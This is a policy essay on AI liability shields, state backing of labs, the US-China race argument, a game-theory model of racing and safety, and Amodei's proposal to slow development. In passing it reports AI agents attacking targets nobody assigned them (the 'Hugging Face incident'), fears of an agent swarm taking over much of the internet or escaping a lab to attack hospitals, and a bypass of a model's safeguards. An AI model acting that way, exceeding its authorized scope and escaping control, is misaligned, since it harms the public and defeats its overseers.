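In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission's jobs, giving nuclear regulation to one new agency and research and development to another. A similar split for AI would put different officials in charge of the public's shares, the government's AI purchases, and the power to stop a release. This would keep a program manager from overruling a safety inspector, but the president and Congress would still have influence over all of these officials.

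The state could also hold its shares in ways that reduce the temptation. A fund without votes could not order a lab to cut corners, though it would still lose money when the lab paid damages. A fund that owned a slice of the whole stock market would have a better reason to want safety. In Alder's accident, it would own part of the power companies as well as part of the lab, so a shield would save it money on the lab but cost it money on the power companies, and it would gain most if the accident never happened.

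Victims and state courts provide another separate check, because they can hold a lab to account without its federal owner's permission. Federal preemption of state tort claims would remove that check, so preemption becomes more dangerous as the federal stake grows.

Congress can create a public enterprise without giving it full immunity. The Tennessee Valley Authority is a federally owned electricity company, and the law that created it allows people to sue it. *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019) arose after a fishing boat struck a power line that the company's workers were raising from a river, killing one man and badly injuring another. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the discretionary function exception did not protect the company. A law creating a public AI lab could use the same wording. The authority funds itself by selling electricity, so it pays damages from its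 revenue. A lab funded by yearly grants from Congress would need a reserve to pay damages, or its managers would again be risking someone else's money.

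## The argument from rivalry with China

The race argument is that competition with a rival state justifies state backing or legal protection for developers. Congress might hesitate to risk taxpayers' money on a private lab, or to take away the legal claims of the lab's victims. It will probably hesitate less if it thinks the alternative is losing to China.

It depends on five claims:

- The United States and China are racing to build the most capable AI.
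- Coming second would be very costly.
- Private funding or full liability makes American labs slower than they could be.
- State backing or a liability shield would make them faster.
- The extra speed is worth the extra risk.

Someone can fear China a great deal and still doubt that immunity for OpenAI would help.

### Who makes it

OpenAI has used the argument to ask for access to training data and protection from liability. In March 2025 it told the White House science office that if Chinese developers could train on any data and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over." In the same submission, it proposed that labs cooperating voluntarily with the federal government be protected from liability, including through preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models.

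OpenAI's October 2025 letter, sent nine days before its finance chief suggested a federal backstop, focused on money and electricity. Lehane warned of an "electron gap" with China, which added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51. He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year and presented grants, loans and loan guarantees for suppliers as a way to counter China. China can build power plants and transmission lines much faster than the United States can, but the capacity figures overstate the gap because more than four-fifths of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which run only part of the time.

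The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in November 2024. Its first recommendation was a program like the Manhattan Project, "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability," meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. It wanted multiyear federal contracts for AI, cloud and data-center companies, rather than a government lab, and a top priority rating that would make suppliers fill those companies' orders first.

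The original Manhattan Project also relied on private companies. DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford for a fee of one dollar, and the government indemnified it against the hazards. The project cost about $2 billion, or some $35 billion in today's money. Four American technology companies together expect to invest about twenty times the inflation-adjusted cost in 2026, so it is hard to argue that American AI lacks funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

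Anthropic shares the fear but favors a different policy. In a paper that sets out two scenarios for 2028, it argues that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" and can do so mainly by keeping advanced chips away from China.

### How China pays for its labs

If Beijing were giving its labs more money than American investors could match, the case for matching it would be fairly strong. The main published amounts from 2024 to early 2026 do not suggest this:

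| Source of money | Amount | Who supplies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third national chip fund, 2024 | 344bn yuan ($47.5bn) | Finance ministry, state banks, local governments |
| National AI fund, 2025 | 60bn yuan ($8bn) | State funds, including the chip fund |
| National venture capital fund, launched December 2025 | About 1tn yuan ($140bn) planned over 20 years, for several technologies | Central and local governments, private investors |
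| Shanghai's vouchers for computing, models and data, 2025 | 1bn yuan ($140m) | The city |
| Alibaba's three-year plan for AI and cloud computing, 2025 | 380bn yuan ($53bn) | The company |
| Zhipu's share listing, January 2026 | $558m | Investors in Hong Kong |
| MiniMax's share listing, January 2026 | $619m | Investors in Hong Kong |

Most of the state money goes to chips and infrastructure, or covers many technologies besides AI. The listings of two frontier labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, together raised less than 1.5% of what investors later paid for Anthropic's shares.

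Zhipu is an example of how closely public and private money can mix. In March 2025 it raised 1 billion yuan from state investors in Hangzhou, 500 million from Zhuhai and 300 million from Chengdu, about $250 million in all. Chinese cities compete for labs much as American states compete for car factories. Zhipu's private shareholders already included some of China's largest internet companies when it sold shares to the public in January 2026.

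DeepSeek, whose models alarmed American investors in early 2025, had been funded by the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In 2024, Liang told an interviewer that money had never been the obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

Bank of America estimated that China would invest $84–98 billion in AI during 2025, with up to $56 billion coming from government programs, so the state may well have supplied more than half. But four American companies invested roughly $400 billion that year with hardly any government money. Published totals for China also omit some government support, such as cheap land and the electricity discounts of up to half that some local governments give to data centers using Chinese chips. Even with a generous allowance for these, China's investment would be well below that of the four American companies.

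The Cairo Review calls the Chinese system "state steering." Beijing influences private labs through the computing power it allocates, the contracts state companies sign, the standards it sets, and the registration it requires for models. On this account, Beijing can compel a lab to cooperate, but to get good work it needs the labs' engineers, customers and competition with each other. It does not take the labs over because a lab that answered mainly to officials could lose all three.

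The Cairo Review also describes China's AI program as aimed largely at economic growth. The national "AI Plus" policy spreads AI through factories, hospitals and government offices. The article finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency.

There is good evidence that the two countries are competing, and Beijing has said since 2017 that it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. Evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence is much weaker. Officials might have approved most of the spending in the table whether they wanted better factories or a decisive weapon.

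### What second place would cost

Dario Amodei fears a Chinese lead because China is "currently autocratic and operates a high-tech surveillance state," a statement that *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes critically. His concern is serious because a government that already watches its citizens closely could do so far more thoroughly with better AI, and might use it against other countries.

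How much a lead matters also depends on how long it lasts. With most technologies, the follower catches up a little later, and the leader keeps some profit and a temporary military advantage. AI might be different if it speeds up AI research. Suppose China is six months behind when an American model doubles the pace of research. By the time a Chinese model can do the same, the American labs have done work that would have taken twelve months at the old pace. China is still six months behind, but that gap now represents twice as much progress.

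If the pace of AI progress kept doubling, a six-month lead might eventually be enough to disable a rival's weapons or defenses. The view that coming second would be a catastrophe rather than a setback depends on this assumption. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. This is evidence of acceleration, but nobody has evidence that a lead of months would become permanent. Espionage, copying or a change in methods could end it.

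Coming first is also worth much less if the winner cannot control what it has built. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. A country would gain nothing if its lab were first to release a far more capable version of those agents.

### What a subsidy or a shield buys

Extra money speeds up a lab only if a lack of money is holding it back. OpenAI could have used the $9 billion missing from its autumn fundraising. But labs also compete for chips and electricity, and new supplies of both take years to build. If chip factories are already running at full capacity and the government gives every American lab another $10 billion, the labs will bid up the price of the same chips. The money would do more if it went into a new factory or power plant, which somewhat supports what OpenAI asked for in October 2025.

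Speeding up American labs does not necessarily lengthen their lead over Chinese labs. Suppose Chinese labs learn from each American model and match it eight months later. A subsidy that brings the next American model forward by three months also brings the Chinese copy forward by three months, so the lead is still eight months. Better security against theft would lengthen the lead without speeding up AI development.

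Chhabra (2025), who handles national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in weaker competitors, but Liang's complaint supports the claim. If both are right, export controls protect the American lead more than a loan guarantee could, without exposing taxpayers to losses or limiting victims' right to compensation.

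Liability has cost the labs little money so far. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement equaled about eight days of its recent operating expenses. In the earlier example with three levels of care, a developer facing full liability paid $350 million in precautions and average damages, which would be less than two days' expenses for Anthropic. A government that wanted to relieve a lab of that expense could give it $350 million. Financially, the lab could then move as fast as it would with immunity, and liability would still give it a reason to be careful.

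The better argument for a shield is that it saves time. Alder, the hypothetical lab with a flaw in its model, needed two months to fix the flaw. If America leads China by only a few months, two months is a large part of that lead. A lab with immunity would skip such fixes more often, and so would be faster.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the size of four quantities. Say a policy raises the chance of leading by *a*, and leading instead of following is worth *V*. The policy also raises the chance of a disaster by *b*, and the disaster does harm *H*. The policy is worth having if

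*aV* > *bH*

Suppose *V* is $10 trillion and immunity raises the chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 0.05% to 1%, as going from high care to none did in the earlier example. That adds $47.5 billion in expected losses, so immunity breaks even if it raises the chance of leading by about half a percentage point.

That threshold is low, which explains why people who think the stakes are enormous find the argument so persuasive. But all four numbers are invented, and supporters of a shield have no measured values for them. A shield should also be compared with other policies, not only with doing nothing. If export controls, better security or a grant can raise *a* by half a point without raising *b*, there is no reason to use immunity to gain the same advantage.

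A shield could even help Chinese developers. The Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have covered any developer above its thresholds that published the required documents, and its definition did not exclude Chinese companies.

### A model of racing and safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled how competition affects safety when *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its speed is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The fastest team wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise, everyone suffers a disaster.

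A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 after a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If they all choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *d* loses about *d*/*n*, because it is more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. But the cut also raises its chance of winning by *d*/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*. The teams stop cutting when the loss equals the gain:

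*d*/*n* = *dse*/μ, so *s* = μ/(*ne*)

(If this comes to more than 1, they choose full safety.)

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*). If the teams also know one another's capabilities, the leader's choice depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. The runner-up could then overtake only by becoming so unsafe that it would prefer to lose.

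The table gives the chance of disaster from these formulas when μ = 1, meaning a team can gain as much speed by dropping every precaution as by being the best instead of the worst.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Know only their own capability | Know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

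Enmity makes disaster more likely in every column, and so do extra teams in these examples. But an extra team can help when enmity is very low and teams know only their own capability, because the best of three teams is probably more capable than the best of two and can take more precautions. The danger falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more than recklessness.

The researchers were surprised to find that teams take the most care when they know neither their own strength nor their rivals', because taking risks could lose a team a race it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak can compete only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to respond. But learning about rivals is not always worse than knowing only one's own strength, as the first and third rows show.

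The best case for a subsidy comes from the formula Δ/*e*, which sets the leader's safety level at its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 20%. A subsidy that doubles the lead raises this to 40%, because a lab that is further ahead can be more careful without being overtaken. But if China responds with a subsidy that restores the old gap, safety returns to 20% and both governments have spent the money. Halving the enmity would also raise safety to 40%, and neither side would have a reason to undo it.

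The model does not account for immunity because it assumes that every team bears the full loss from a disaster. A team that expected to escape part of that loss would choose less safety, even with the same lead over its rivals.

The model's results depend on its assumptions, and several are doubtful. It assumes there is one winner, one finishing line and no smaller accidents that might frighten people into caution. It also assumes that nobody can make an agreement or impose a penalty, and that safety always slows a developer down. But safety can also help a developer compete, since a bank or hospital may refuse to buy an AI system it can't trust. The percentages are therefore no guide to the real chance of disaster. The model does show that even if both countries are racing and badly want to win, more speed can leave each of them worse off.

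### How talk of a race can start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of the race itself. Talk of a race can lead governments to treat safety as a delay and foreign researchers as a threat, even if the rival isn't racing. It also makes careful discussion of rules harder and can persuade the rival to start racing. An actual race adds pressure to cut corners and raises the risk of conflict, and a win would leave a great deal of power in few hands.

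The Manhattan Project is an uncomfortable precedent for the argument from rivalry. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The project continued, though one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left because the German threat had gone. Within five years the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, with the help of stolen American designs.

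The Cairo Review describes a similar misreading today. Chinese analysts take the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the company's work with the National Security Agency, as proof that American labs belong to a military project. American analysts see the state steering Chinese labs and conclude that Beijing has effectively nationalized them. Each government can then cite the other's behavior to justify more control of its own companies. The article lists conditions under which Beijing might take over a lab, including evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold first.

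Comparing AI to nuclear weapons adds to this, because Beijing may take a chief executive's warning as a statement of American policy. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, rejects the comparison and points out that his chips also run video games and medical scanners. He has a financial interest in selling chips to China, but Beijing may misread such comparisons whatever his motives are.

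Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a Manhattan Project for AI wrongly assumes rival states would accept permanent inferiority. They expect a threatened state to sabotage the project instead, first through cyberattacks and perhaps eventually through physical attacks. The project would be hard to hide because it would need data centers on the scale of a power station.

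### One rivalry, several policies

People who accept that America is in a race, and that losing it would be terrible, can still reach very different conclusions about what to do.

If AI really could decide a war, it seems odd to leave it with private companies that a foreign state can steal from and whose founders can refuse orders. That reasoning leads toward soft nationalization or outright state ownership, although the usual conclusion is a subsidy or a liability shield. China's experience suggests a drawback to state control, since too much steering could drive away the people who make its labs good, according to the Cairo Review.

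The race is also an argument for stricter liability. The United States could lose its lead after a bad accident, and a lab that expected to pay for accidents would work harder to avoid them. Nuclear power is a cautionary example. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, federal regulators did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012. High costs and weak demand had already stopped many orders, so the accident was only part of the cause. China, which had no commercial reactors in 1979, now operates nearly sixty.

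Something similar has happened with AI on a small scale. When the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable after learning of a way around its safeguards, customers abroad saw that they could lose access to an American model overnight. The Cairo Review predicts that such episodes will make freely downloadable Chinese models more attractive. A lab would have done more for American leadership by finding and fixing the problem itself than by releasing the model a month earlier.

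The other possibility is a slowdown. If racing carries a high risk of disaster for both countries, both gain by agreeing not to race. This conclusion gives the danger as much weight as the rivalry, and an unexpected supporter endorsed it in 2026.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei published his first pacing essay on September 12. He had changed his mind about speed because of AI's growing part in building its successors and because of the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet, and he thought an extra year or two for safety work would greatly reduce the risk.

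His plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order. Labs would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that others could check whether the labs were keeping their promises. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

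An agreement among the labs to hold back their models could break antitrust law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wants an American antitrust waiver for this purpose, and that Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. The Defense Production Act is a precedent, since it lets a president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defense and gives those who follow them a defense against antitrust claims.

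Labs could abuse an antitrust waiver. Once they are allowed to discuss how fast to release models, they can easily go on to discuss prices or how to keep out a newcomer. Congress could avoid much of this risk by setting the limits itself, because labs do not need a waiver to obey the same law.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and a speed limit on AI that builds better AI. Labs might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also disclosed a delay to its own training.

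*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture," by which he meant that big companies want rules that hurt their smaller rivals. That can happen, since a rich lab can afford auditors more easily than a startup. But a speed limit on the most capable models would bind Anthropic before almost anyone else, so the charge fits an agreement drawn up by the labs better than it fits this part of the law. The charge would also fit the law if Congress set the thresholds low enough to catch startups.

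Others think the plan is too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Speaking for the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown at home could not last long enough. The group would pause research at once to show Beijing that America is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American labs would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

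Amodei rejects a pause that America takes alone, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei said in early December he would support a pause only if it were verifiable and included China. He and Lifland's group therefore disagree less about the goal than about who should stop first and how much a year or two can improve safety.

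Amodei's September plan also urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools out of Chinese hands. China's commerce ministry dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). From Beijing's perspective, the plan would leave China behind with fewer chips. Amodei can reply that America's lead gives it time to slow down. Both have a point, and any agreement would probably have to give China something for accepting second place, such as access to medical AI or a share in the benefits of the leading models.

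### What an agreement would need

Some invented numbers show when a slowdown is possible. Suppose America values a lead at 80, second place at 20, a slowdown by both countries at 60, and a disaster at 0. If one country races alone, there is a 30% chance of disaster. If both race, the chance is 40% and either is equally likely to lead. America's average results are then:

| | China slows down | China races |
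| --- | --- | --- |
| America slows down | 60 | 14 |
| America races | 56 | 30 |

America does best to slow down if China slows down and to race if China races. If China values the outcomes similarly, an agreement can last because neither country gains by breaking it. But if racing while China slowed down carried only a 10% risk of disaster, it would be worth 72, and America would race whatever China did. With these values, the risk has to exceed 25% before either country would want to slow down. Supporters of the race argument usually assume the risk is lower, often without saying so.

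Trust matters too. If America thinks China will keep its word with probability *t*, slowing down is better when

60*t* + 14(1 − *t*) > 56*t* + 30(1 − *t*)

which requires *t* to be above 80%. An agreement without inspections would struggle to produce that much confidence between these two governments.

The governments have agreed to much less so far. They held talks on AI in New York in September, which the state-run China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. Days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts welcomed the working groups. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while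 Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatens humanity.

Trump then returned to self-regulation. On September 29 he signed an accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By October 2 Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

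His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, sounded more interested. Bessent, who had refused to shield the labs from liability, said on November 10 that a new dialogue with China would cover how to test advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he expected the two countries to keep competing. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

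The channel could still be useful. If agents escaped from a Chinese lab and attacked American hospitals, a quick call might stop Washington from treating an accident as an act of war. But neither country would learn from it how fast the other was advancing. Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who wrote the "electron gap" letter, has since suggested an international body, potentially including China, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectors. Inspectors could look for large training runs, which need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Their job would get harder each year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of both.
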